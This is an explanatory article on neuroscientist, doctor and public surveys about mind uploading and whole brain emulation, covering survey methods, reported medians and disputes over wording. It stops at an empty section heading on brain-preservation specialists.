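# Expert surveys and public opinion on mind uploading, and their effect on research funding

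## What mind uploading means and what a survey of it can measure

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that copies the working structure of a person's brain into a computer, so that the copy thinks and behaves as the person did. Its supporters hope that the person would live on in the copy. Neuroscientists mostly discuss only the technical part, which they call whole brain emulation. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) noted in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the Oxford roadmap that was the starting point for later technical work, that emulation is informally called "uploading", but the workshop behind the roadmap deliberately left aside personal identity and ethics. An expert who forecasts emulation is therefore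 not necessarily forecasting that anyone will survive death through it.

### The proposed procedure

The work starts with a living or newly dead brain. In a living animal, researchers can record neural activity with electrodes, which pick up signals from hundreds or thousands of cells, or with microscopes that show fluorescent markers brightening as neurons become active. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found no animal of any species in which a team had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once while distinguishing each neuron and each of its signals.

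Preserving a dead brain means fixing or cooling it at death so that its structure lasts. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, describe two broad approaches. Pure cryopreservation fills the tissue with chemicals that stop ice from forming, then cools it to a glass-like state. Aldehyde fixation uses formaldehyde or a similar compound to lock proteins in place, which preserves the shape of the cells very well but alters their chemistry. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, the method mentioned most often by the survey writers discussed below, fixes the brain first and then cools it. In every jurisdiction McKenzie and colleagues know of, a team must wait for a legal pronouncement of death before starting.

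A fixed brain has no electrical activity, so uploading a mind from one depends on long-term memory being stored in the brain's physical structure. There is some reason to think that it is. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their old memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of neuroscientists, cites this evidence at the start.

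The next step is to scan the brain, which destroys it with current methods. Technicians cut the fixed tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and the connections between them. It omits, among other things, the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

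To turn the map into a model, programmers give every neuron an equation. In a simple version, the neuron accumulates incoming current, fires when it reaches a threshold, and resets. More elaborate versions track the ion channels in its membrane. The programmers then adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches recordings from the living brain. Where they have no recordings, they must infer those numbers from the brain's structure, which is not enough to determine many of them. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis was that building the model requires only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes, not an understanding of the brain as a whole.

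Finally, the model needs a simulated or robotic body. Artificial senses provide the model's input, its output moves the limbs, and researchers compare the resulting behaviour with the original animal's.

By May 2026, according to the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, scientists had basic models of nearly all the neurons of a roundworm and a fruit fly, but only of certain brain regions in the mouse. The institute thought human emulation was probably a few decades away. In September, the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* described a synapse-by-synapse map of a human brain as far beyond technical and economic reach, and Mineault told readers who had enjoyed clips of virtual flies playing video games that "we have not uploaded flies".

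### Emulation against simulation, destructive against gradual

Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish emulating a brain from merely simulating it. They describe a system by its state x(t), which changes under inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own rule F, simulates the original if the same inputs and starting state produce the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the original only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition is too strict for brains, which very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which two runs that start from almost identical states soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

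Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but the diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. If a friend asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

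The method of copying also matters, at least to most people's intuitions. In *Mind Uploading*, a philosophical analysis, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes three forms. In destructive uploading, the scan destroys the brain, for example by slicing it. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would each learn to mimic one neuron and then replace it, over hours or years, until nothing biological remained. In nondestructive uploading, the scan would leave the original person alive alongside the copy, but Chalmers saw no technology on the horizon that could do this.

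Many writers conclude that gradual replacement preserves the person while scanning and copying produces somebody else. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two procedures are equivalent in this respect, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. Whoever is right, a survey respondent who pictures gradual replacement is judging a different procedure from one who pictures a brain being sliced and scanned, even if both answer the same question about "mind uploading".

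### Four questions under one name

Surveys about uploading cover four separate questions: whether it is possible in principle, by what year it will happen, whether the copy would be the same person, and whether governments and funders should allow it or pay for it. News reports, and sometimes the researchers themselves, treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

Possibility in principle is the most abstract of these. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues told their respondents to imagine an ideal preservation that had worked, because they wanted views on where memory resides and not on the skill of preservation teams. Answering yes under those terms implies philosophical commitments but no opinion about practice. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reviews the objection that consciousness might depend on how neurons pass information between electrical and chemical form, in which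 case a copy made at the level of cells and connections could fail to reproduce it.

An estimate of when emulation will arrive may or may not assume that it will. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran 100,000 random scenarios and found a 50 per cent chance of emulation before 2064, assuming it ever arrives, but declined to estimate how likely that was. Someone who accepts Sandberg's date and gives emulation a 40 per cent chance of ever being feasible should therefore put the chance of seeing it by 2064 at 20 per cent. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues instead let respondents answer "Never", so their dates already account for people who doubt it will happen.

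No engineering result settles whether the copy would be the same person. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose scan leaves him unharmed, so that there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see why killing the original should turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers thinks that a good enough upload would be conscious and leans towards thinking that he would survive as one, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before uploading. The definition in the neuroscientists' survey requires an internal causal structure so close to the original that behaviour would be indistinguishable, but it does not address survival.

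Whether people would permit or fund uploading research depends on their values as well as their forecasts. Some philosophers oppose creating conscious software because they think it might succeed. Chomanski cites worries about artificial suffering on an enormous scale, which led Thomas Metzinger to call for a ban on research into artificial consciousness. Someone who doubts that a person would survive uploading could still fund the work, since a partial model of a brain might be useful for testing drugs. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to set moral and social consequences aside, so their results don't show whether respondents support or oppose uploading.

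An expert may think mind uploading is possible without thinking that the patient would survive it. For example, a neurologist might expect a computer to be able to reproduce a patient's brain in about a century, but believe that the patient would be dead and the program would be a different person with his memories. She might vote to fund the research to help dementia patients, and also to ban clinics from selling uploading to dying people. A journalist could accurately count her among the experts who think mind uploading is possible.

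Many of the same forecasters have also given dates for human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as human workers. Surveys word this definition in several ways, and the wording changes the answers. The two topics belong together because emulation was long one of the standard proposed routes to such a machine. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) described it as a way to get software intelligence by copying biological intelligence, "without necessarily understanding it". In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a better-defined target than AI research, because AI researchers had no clear measure of their distance from success. Language models have since made much progress without emulation. Max Schons, who led the 2025 emulation report, told the Allen Institute that these models are in a sense brain simulators,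 because they replicate some human behaviour without the brain's architecture.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the forecasts in later sections are medians. Half of the respondents gave a higher answer than the median and half a lower one, so a few people who write "next year" or "never" have little effect on it. A median can still mislead when opinion is split. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists for the probability that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information for someone, in theory, to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 41 per cent, but the answers bunched around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so few of the neuroscientists seem to have held a view close to the median.

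To find out when people expect a technology to arrive, researchers often ask each person for the years by which they are 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that it will exist. For the emulation of a mouse, the median answers were 2045, 2065 and 2095. The fifty years between the first and last dates reflect how unsure a typical respondent was, while disagreement among respondents shows only in the spread of answers for a single confidence level. These respondents chose from a list that ran in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never", so the survey could record dates beyond this century only roughly.

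An agreement share is the percentage of respondents who agree with a statement, and journalists easily mistake it for a probability. If a hundred people each think a claim 60 per cent likely, all of them may tick "agree", giving an agreement share of 100 per cent and a median probability of 60 per cent. In the neuroscientists' survey, 45.6 per cent agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static map of a brain, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. The 45.6 per cent is a share of respondents, whereas the 41 per cent above is a level of confidence in a somewhat different proposition, so it is a coincidence that the two figures are close.

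The response rate is the share of invited people who take part. It was 12.1 per cent among the memory specialists with working addresses and 7.3 per cent in a larger group drawn from a computational neuroscience conference, despite payments of $75 and $20. Low rates leave much room for nonresponse bias, the distortion that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not. If 7 per cent of a group reply and 46 per cent of those who reply agree, the true share of the whole group that agrees could be anywhere from about 3 to about 96 per cent. Narrowing that range requires an argument that the people who did not reply resemble those who did.

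Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have a fair answer to the concern about self-selection, since their invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and gave enthusiasts for uploading no special reason to respond. They also point out that about three quarters of those who began the survey finished it, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns only people who had already decided to take part.

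The results of a public poll depend partly on who is sampled. For a nationally representative sample, pollsters recruit or weight respondents to match the country's population on traits such as age, education and region. An opt-in panel, such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk, consists of people who have signed up to take paid surveys online. Weighting can correct for a panel with too many graduates, but it can correct for too many people at ease with computers only if the pollster has measured that trait and knows how common it is in the country. Ease with computers is likely to affect someone's view of living in one, so a percentage from an opt-in panel is poor evidence of what a nation thinks.

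Wording can also change answers. A framing effect is a shift in responses caused by describing the same facts differently, as when one version of a question says that the procedure "transfers" a mind and another says that it "copies" one. Changing the scenario itself is different. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues added recordings from the living brain to their hypothetical case, the median probability that a faithful emulation could be made rose from 40 to 62 per cent, which was reasonable because the imagined procedure had more information to draw on. People also encounter loose wording before they are surveyed. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and the press began to talk of uploading consciousness, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

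Researchers can detect framing effects by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving each half a different version of a question. An opt-in panel works quite well for this, even if neither half is very representative of the country, because random assignment means that a difference between the halves comes from the wording.

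## Surveys of neuroscientists

When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues began emailing neuroscientists in August 2024, they knew of no earlier survey of what experts think memories are physically made of. They also asked about emulation, because an emulated animal that remembered the original's life would be good evidence that brain structure stores memories. Respondents gave median probabilities of 40 and 62 per cent for emulation, depending on the scenario. In April 2025 a group at the University of Navarra in Spain put a single statement about "mental uploading" to many more neuroscientists, and about 22 per cent agreed that uploading would happen. Much of the gap between the results comes from how the two teams asked their questions.

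### Who answered the memory survey

The first part of the sample consisted of specialists on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues searched a medical database for papers on the subject, added the writers of a recent book, and emailed 305 people, of whom 33 replied. For the second part, they took all 4,125 addresses in the 2022 to 2024 abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and received 279 replies. About nine in ten of the 312 respondents therefore came from one conference. The preprint called the COSYNE group "General Neuroscientists", but the journal version mostly uses "COSYNE Neuroscientists", which is more accurate.

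The team at first offered no payment to a tenth of the conference group, got substantially fewer replies from them, and then extended the $20 reward to everyone. Even with payment, only 7.3 per cent of the conference group and 12.1 per cent of the specialists replied, and 230 people finished the questionnaire.

In 2016 several leading engram researchers declared a "clear consensus" that specific assemblies of synapses hold the memory trace. Of the neuroscientists surveyed, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than of molecular details. They agreed much less about what would have to be measured to read out a memory. Most thought it would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, and most thought atomic detail was unnecessary. An ordinary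 electron-microscope map shows the shapes of cells but little about which molecules are where, so a neuroscientist can believe that synapses store memories and still doubt that a connectome is enough to recover them.

Respondents could also tick what they would want besides a static map. The most popular choice was recordings of changing neural activity (46.5 per cent), followed by information about the animal's experiences and mental states (43 per cent). Only 5.2 per cent called the question fundamentally flawed.

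### Three probabilities and their conditions

The team then asked for probabilities under three sets of assumptions. An emulation had to behave so much like the original that nobody could tell them apart.

| What respondents had to assume | What they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Successful aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation of a laboratory animal's brain | Whether enough information remains to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories | 41% |
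| A detailed structural map of one animal's brain, plus many activity recordings from other members of its species | Whether someone could in theory make an emulation that accurately reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
| A complete structural map, fine enough to include whatever matters for memory, plus detailed electrical recordings from the same animal's brain cells | The same | 62% |

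All three scenarios concern an animal, but Zeleznikow-Johnston described the 40 per cent question as one about a human brain in a podcast interview with Greenberg (2025), *Should we try to live forever?* The difference matters because the same respondents expected the first human emulation about sixty years after the first mouse emulation.

The first two medians are oddly close. An emulation would need far more than one or two of an animal's memories to reproduce its behaviour, so emulation ought to be clearly less probable than decoding one or two memories. The extra recordings in the second scenario may explain part of this. Many respondents may also have answered both questions from one general feeling about whether structure is enough. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the respondents fall in the same order on both questions.

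Answers to the decoding question clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The team checked this with a dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak. If opinion had one peak, a departure this large would occur by chance in about one in ninety samples.

Andrew McKenzie, the survey's third author, looked for the cause of the split in *How likely is brain preservation to work?*. He noticed that people who gave low answers to the decoding question also tended to doubt that anyone could read a memory from a static snapshot, or build an emulation without recordings from the same animal. He concluded that they mainly objected to relying on static structure alone, because they thought researchers would have to record each brain's activity before preserving it. The split is part of a wider disagreement over how molecular changes relate to stored information, which The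 Transmitter's *What makes memories last* calls a "conceptual chasm".

McKenzie thinks the objectors are very probably wrong. He argues that memories must lie in stable physical patterns because they survive cardiac arrest and last for years. This is a strong reason to believe that the brain's structure holds the information, but a weaker reason to believe that anyone could interpret it. Researchers would have to know how a synapse's shape and chemistry determine what it does, and they could learn this from other animals only if the relation is much the same across brains. A respondent who doubts that it is could accept that memories lie in stable physical patterns and still answer 10 per cent.

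### Dates for a worm, a mouse and a human

The team next asked about dates. These are the median years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

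Because respondents chose from a fixed list of years, 2125 covers any date from about 2110 to 2137. The 10 per cent date is in some ways the most useful of the figures for human emulation. A typical respondent gave a one in ten chance of it happening within about fifty years, which is within the lifetime of many people alive now.

The 90 per cent date is harder to believe. Half of the respondents were at least 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2200. But half also gave at most a 62 per cent chance that an animal could be emulated, even in theory, using a full structural map and recordings from that same animal. Very few people could consistently hold both views unless they expected a richer source of data. Some respondents probably assumed that emulation would arrive when they chose a date, although "Never" was on the list. Only 10.3 per cent gave human emulation less than a one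 in ten chance of ever happening.

### Expertise and age

The engram specialists gave a median probability of 30 per cent that a preserved brain would retain decodable memories, against 50 per cent for the conference group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but with about thirty specialists the test could easily have missed a real gap of that size. Respondents' ratings of their own knowledge of memory research (correlation −0.08), knowledge of brain preservation (−0.01) and experience in neural modelling (0.14) did not correlate significantly with their estimates. Estimates also did not differ significantly between laboratory scientists and theorists, or between people with and without a doctorate.

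Older respondents did give lower probabilities, with a modest but significant correlation of −0.23. The survey cannot show whether people grow more sceptical with age or whether younger neuroscientists have learned a different picture of the brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report one small exception to the pattern for expertise, which is that people who rated themselves more expert on memory were somewhat less likely to think that anyone could make an emulation without recordings from the same animal.

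By far the strongest correlation, 0.76, was between respondents' own estimates and their guesses about what other neuroscientists would say. Respondents who gave estimates near 10 per cent or near 75 per cent thought their colleagues would give similar ones. A neuroscientist who tells a reporter what "the field" thinks of uploading may therefore be giving mostly a personal opinion.

### The Navarra survey

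Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, invited a much wider group. They used a script to collect 280,225 email addresses, covering everyone who had published in a neuroscience journal in the previous ten years. About 52,000 invitations bounced and 3,164 people responded, a rate of 1.39 per cent of the invitations delivered. The team excluded those who declined the terms or skipped most of the questions, leaving 2,657 respondents. Most were over forty and worked in Western Europe or North America, and the most common fields were clinical and cognitive neuroscience.

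The questions were mainly philosophical. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale from "totally disagree" to "totally agree", the statement that neuroscience will achieve "mental uploading", in which a person's mental activity "can be transferred to a synthetic device". In total, 21.85 per cent agreed partially or totally, or at most about 580 people. This was the lowest level of agreement with any of seven optimistic or sweeping statements about the brain and neuroscience. More people agreed that neuroscience will read minds by recording brain activity (38.34 per cent), and more than half agreed that it will enable a full understanding of the human being.

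The same survey offers a rough check on whether the doubters object to uploading in principle. In it, 34.69 per cent of respondents agreed that a human being is a set of functions that different physical substrates could implement. This view, called functionalism, is the usual philosophical ground for thinking that a computer could run a mind. Agreement was some 13 points higher than for uploading, so at least one respondent in eight accepted functionalism without agreeing that neuroscience will achieve uploading.

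The team used principal component analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. The uploading statement fell into a group with other optimistic predictions and with reductive physicalism, the view that all mental activity reduces to the functioning of the brain, which 63.62 per cent of respondents endorsed. Two questions about whether computation is a good framework for understanding the brain formed a separate group, which is a little surprising because uploading presupposes that a computer can do what a brain does.

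Scores on the optimistic and reductionist group were higher among molecular and cellular neuroscientists, and lower among clinical neuroscientists and people trained in the humanities or social sciences. People who had lived longest in Eastern Europe or East Asia scored higher than those who had lived longest in Western Europe. Agnostics, Buddhists, Catholics, Jews and Protestants all scored lower than atheists. Scores did not differ significantly by age or sex, although older people had been more doubtful in the memory survey.

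These patterns are weak evidence about views on uploading in particular. Answers on uploading correlated at only 0.45 with the group score, against 0.81 for the statement that neuroscience can or will explain the neural correlates of any mental process. The score therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in answers on uploading (0.45² ≈ 0.2). Catholic neuroscientists had lower group scores than atheists, and the same may be true for uploading, but the difference could come entirely from their views on consciousness or mental illness.

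### Why 22 per cent and 62 per cent can both be right

Navarro-Peña and colleagues compare their figure of roughly 20 per cent with the memory survey's 62 per cent and describe their respondents as "more conservative". But their figure is a share of people, while the memory survey's is a level of confidence.

The same beliefs can produce different survey results depending on the question. Suppose ten neuroscientists give the following probabilities that someone will achieve uploading: 5, 10, 10, 25, 35, 45, 45, 50, 75 and 80 per cent. The median is 40 per cent. If a survey instead asks them whether they agree with the statement "Neuroscience will achieve uploading", the five who gave 35 per cent or less will disagree, and the three who gave 45 or 50 per cent will probably tick "neither agree nor disagree". Only the last two will agree, so the agreement share will be 20 per cent.

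Futurism, a technology news site, misreported the median probability of 40 per cent as a share of respondents, writing that "about 40 percent of those surveyed" thought scientists would one day extract memories from preserved brains. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* distinguished the probability from the share of respondents. Advocates have also simplified the result. One online post is titled *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, although the survey question assumed that preservation had succeeded.

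The example of ten invented people shows how 22 per cent could agree when the median estimate is 40 per cent, but it can't explain that result when the median is 62 per cent. If half of a group thinks something is at least 62 per cent likely, about half should agree that it will happen, unless they want more certainty before ticking even "partially agree". Much of the remaining difference must come from the questions and from who answered them.

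The 62 per cent was for what someone could do "in theory" with an animal's brain, whereas the Navarra statement was a prediction that neuroscience *will* do it with a human's. The memory survey's dates for human emulation are a closer match. Half of its respondents were at least 50 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2125, so one might expect close to half to agree that it will happen eventually, which is still about twice the Navarra share.

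Part of that gap may come from the word "transferred". The memory survey's definition requires an emulation to behave like the original, but a "transfer" of mental activity suggests that the mind itself moves to the machine. Neuroscientists who expect the copy to be unconscious, or to be conscious but someone else, therefore have reason to disagree. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, an essay about a later survey of doctors, Zeleznikow-Johnston acknowledges that his team did not ask the neuroscientists whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person. The Navarra statement also credits the achievement to neuroscience, so someone who expects computer engineers to do it might hesitate to agree.

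The respondents differed too. COSYNE attendees mostly build or test mathematical models of the brain. In the Navarra sample, only 44.41 per cent said the computational theory of the brain was useful for their research. The memory researchers had also just read a page of background on preservation and emulation, while the Navarra respondents read one sentence about uploading in a ten-minute questionnaire about free will, the mind and the brain. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed without asking the same group both wordings.

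### Reasons behind the answers

Six MIT researchers explained their views in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026). The institute chose them, and five of the six belong to two laboratories, so their opinions illustrate the reasoning behind each view but cannot show how common it is.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, notes that researchers have failed to emulate the worm's brain activity even though its complete wiring diagram is well established. He infers that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information, and proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings from the whole animal as it behaves. Someone who reasons this way would give a much higher answer once the scenario includes recordings. The argument is not decisive, because the failure could also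 reflect how little effort has gone into the worm, or gaps in the methods for fitting a model.

Ila Fiete, a professor who directs a centre for computational neuroscience, is more hopeful and thinks transferring consciousness "could be possible". She points to recent studies that combine a connectome with machine learning to infer what individual neurons do. These studies rely on existing knowledge of the circuits involved, and she thinks the challenge is to extend them to a whole brain, where researchers do not know what most circuits do. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping the brain, says neuroscientists do not even agree on how accurate an emulation would have to be. Some think it is enough to match recorded activity, while others want the biophysics of every cell. Survey respondents who expect the same technical progress could therefore give very different dates for "emulation".

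The others were more concerned with consciousness than with modelling the brain. Alan Jasanoff, who wrote a book on the biological basis of the mind, thinks that even a complete map of the brain's interactions would not easily explain why people feel anything, but he adds "never say never". Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theorist, accepts that a detailed simulation could in theory be conscious but sees no reliable way to check. She would not consider herself meaningfully alive if she existed only as thoughts on a computer, and calls the project a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul. Someone with her views could give emulation a high probability in the memory survey and still reject "mental uploading" in the Navarra one. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student, thinks emulation may become real if consciousness depends mainly on the brain's functional organisation, but warns of catastrophe if the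 procedure copies a person's consciousness while the original dies.

Deng also remarked that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, but in Boston he tends to get suspicious looks. If he is right, a survey's result could depend a lot on where the team recruits respondents.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness is the low response rate, especially in the larger survey, where more than 224,000 people apparently received the Navarra invitation and did not respond. Navarro-Peña and colleagues argue that the true rate among neuroscientists must be higher, because their address list included many people who are not neuroscientists and the invitation asked those people not to take part. They concede that the subject may have attracted people already interested in the mind-brain problem, but argue that links between opinions are more likely to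 generalise than the percentages of people who hold them.

That is often true, but it may not be here. If convinced atheist reductionists and convinced religious anti-reductionists tend to answer such questionnaires, while people with milder views ignore them, the respondents would show a stronger link between religion and reductionism than neuroscientists in general do.

The memory survey raises a different worry, because the three people who ran it all have reasons to welcome a high number. According to the competing-interest statement in the preprint by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, a non-profit that preserves brains. Emil Kendziorra, the second author, is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that sells preservation. He also sits on the board of CryoDAO, the association whose grant funded the survey. Zeleznikow-Johnston has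 written a book arguing that society should abolish death.

Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* that he is not a dispassionate scientist and that "motivated reasoning is real". To address this, he published the questions and raw data and invited sceptics to repeat the survey. He was discussing the survey of doctors, but the neuroscientists' questions and answers are public too. He also told Greenberg that the team took names from conference abstracts rather than just asking friends. Others can use the public data to check the arithmetic, but not to find out whether different questions would have produced different answers. An enthusiast is most likely to influence the results through the choice of questions.

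*New Poll Suggests About 29% of Neuroscientists Doubt the Synaptic Memory Theory* (2025), a blog post by someone who denies that brains store memories, criticises the survey's wording and quotes the text that respondents read before answering. They read that memories are "embedded within the complex network structure of the brain" and that some studies had already decoded simple information from brain maps. The question about synapses began with a description of the view it asked about and a supporting citation. There is almost no reason to accept the blogger's own theory of memory, but the complaint about wording is reasonable. The preamble could have raised the 70.5 per cent agreement on synapses, and the remark about decoding could have raised the 41 per cent. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list the preamble among the survey's limitations, but only because its information was incomplete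 and respondents knew very different amounts about the subject. A repeat survey could test whether the wording affected the answers by giving half of the respondents a neutral preamble.

Expertise on memory also probably does not qualify anyone to predict when emulation will arrive. That depends on the speed of microscopes, the cost of computing, the accuracy of automated tracing and how much governments and investors spend, and an expert on synapses has no special knowledge of most of these. In a discussion of the problem with Greenberg, Zeleznikow-Johnston gave the example of Lord Kelvin, a great physicist who had helped to lay undersea telegraph cables and who doubted in 1903 that anyone would ever fly across the Atlantic. Two pilots did so in 1919. Kelvin's mistake is no reason, however, to expect that the neuroscientists are also too pessimistic.

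The team defend their questions about extraction and emulation as a way to learn how respondents think the brain stores memories. They compare this to learning how electrical engineers think a hard drive stores data by asking them about recovering the data after the power goes off. The comparison works well for the questions about memory, since an engineer who knows how a drive stores data can say whether switching it off destroys the data. But the same engineer might have no idea when a company will build a machine to read a damaged drive.

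The McGovern Institute, which is closer to the work of brain mapping, reports that a wiring diagram of the whole mouse brain is probably 10 to 15 years away. If that is right, the diagram should exist by about 2040, some 25 years before the neuroscientists' median date for a mouse emulation. That leaves those years for finding out what the connections do and building the model, the tasks respondents disagreed about most.

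## Surveys of doctors, brain-preservation specialists and philosophers

Other researchers have asked doctors, brain-preservation specialists and philosophers about reviving preserved patients and about whether an emulation of a patient would be the same person. Neither survey of neuroscientists covered these questions. The doctors were more doubtful than the neuroscientists, and the preservation specialists were more hopeful. Most of the philosophers thought that someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would be dead.

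### Doctors and the ideal patient

In October 2025 the team behind the memory survey surveyed 334 doctors in the United States. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports the results. The team recruited the doctors through Sermo, an online community that verifies its members' medical registration. Of the 334, 150 worked in primary care and 184 were specialists, with a cap on each field, such as 40 neurologists and 30 palliative care doctors. Each doctor earned $28 or $43 for a questionnaire of about fifteen minutes.

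The main question described an elderly, mentally intact patient who had asked for preservation while planning for the end of life. The patient's heart stops, and a team completes the preservation within minutes. Scans and biopsies then show that the brain is intact down to the synapses and the positions of key molecules. The doctors estimated the probability that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information behind long-term memory and personality, enough that reviving the patient might be technologically possible, even in the distant future. The median answer was 25.5 per cent.

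Few real patients would do so well, because many die with no preservation team standing by. A doctor who gave 25 per cent in this scenario would presumably give less for someone found dead the next morning.

It is also hard to tell what the 25.5 per cent measures. The scenario already grants that the synapses and key molecules are intact, so a doctor who thinks memories consist of these should be almost certain that the information survives. But the question combined the survival of the information with the possibility of revival, so a doctor who is sure of the first and dismisses the second has no obvious way to answer. The question did not mention computers, and some doctors may have pictured future surgeons repairing the body, so the result bears on uploading only indirectly. The wording "revive this patient" also presupposes that whoever wakes up is the patient.

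A simpler question left out the ideal conditions and asked how plausible it was that preservation could allow "some form of revival". Of the doctors, 27.9 per cent chose "somewhat plausible" or "very plausible", 47 per cent chose the matching "implausible" answers, and the remaining quarter were neutral. Answers to the two questions were only moderately correlated (0.45), even though the questions were about nearly the same thing.

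*According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* reports median estimates between about 20 and 30 per cent for every specialty. Neurosurgeons were slightly more hopeful and palliative care doctors slightly less, but the groups were too small to show whether these differences were real. Older doctors were no more doubtful than younger ones, although older neuroscientists were. Doctors who already knew something about preservation gave higher estimates (a correlation of 0.26), so Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that teaching doctors about the procedure could change their attitudes. That follows only if knowledge produced the optimism, and they acknowledge that doctors already interested in life extension may have read more about preservation.

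The team also points out that the doctors' figure of 25.5 per cent is higher than the 22 per cent of patients who reach a hospital ward alive after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. This comparison tells us little, because the 22 per cent is based on counting actual survivors, while the doctors were guessing about something nobody has ever done.

### What the doctors would allow

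Doctors were much more willing to allow preservation than to believe it could work. Preservation teams pump chemicals through the blood vessels, and clots that form after the heart stops can block the flow. The doctors considered whether a colleague should be free to give a dying patient heparin, which prevents clots, purely to improve the preservation. They also considered a case in which a patient has chosen assisted dying and preservation begins while the patient is unconscious but the heart is still beating. The law now requires waiting until death is declared.

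| What the doctors judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Revival through preservation is plausible | 27.9% | 47.0% |
| Doctors should be free to give heparin to improve preservation | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| Preservation after an assisted death should be legal | 68.0% | 11.4% |
| Starting before the heart stops, in assisted dying, should be legal | 44.3% | 28.8% |
| Helping a patient to get preservation can be compassionate care | 58.1% | 20.1% |
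| Personally comfortable with a patient choosing it | 49.1% | 30.0% |

The wording of the survey probably explains some of this support. The question about compassionate care described a terminally ill patient who was afraid of "ceasing to exist forever" and whose distress had already eased at the prospect of preservation. Few doctors would say that helping such a person could never be compassionate.

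The doctors also compared preservation with schemes that give dying patients unproven drugs. About two thirds considered the two ethically equivalent, though the team describes this share as the "vast majority". The most common answer, at 39.2 per cent, was that the two are similarly ethically *problematic*, and another 28.4 per cent saw no significant difference. A further 18.3 per cent considered preservation more problematic.

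Self-selection is a greater concern here than in the survey of neuroscientists, whose invitation mentioned only memory. The doctors were invited to a survey about "preservation procedures post declaration of death", so those who found the idea absurd could ignore it, and the team does not report how many doctors saw the invitation. The team excluded 41 people, about one in nine of those who started the main questions, for finishing in under three minutes. Others who took slightly longer may not have read the scenarios carefully. Zeleznikow-Johnston expects a repeat of the survey in five or ten years to produce higher numbers.

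Only 23 of the 1,487 written comments mentioned consciousness or personal identity. One doctor thought it "very difficult to restore something we don't understand". Nothing in the survey prompted respondents to think about a computer emulation, so the low count does not show that the other commenters would accept one as being the patient.

### Brain-preservation specialists

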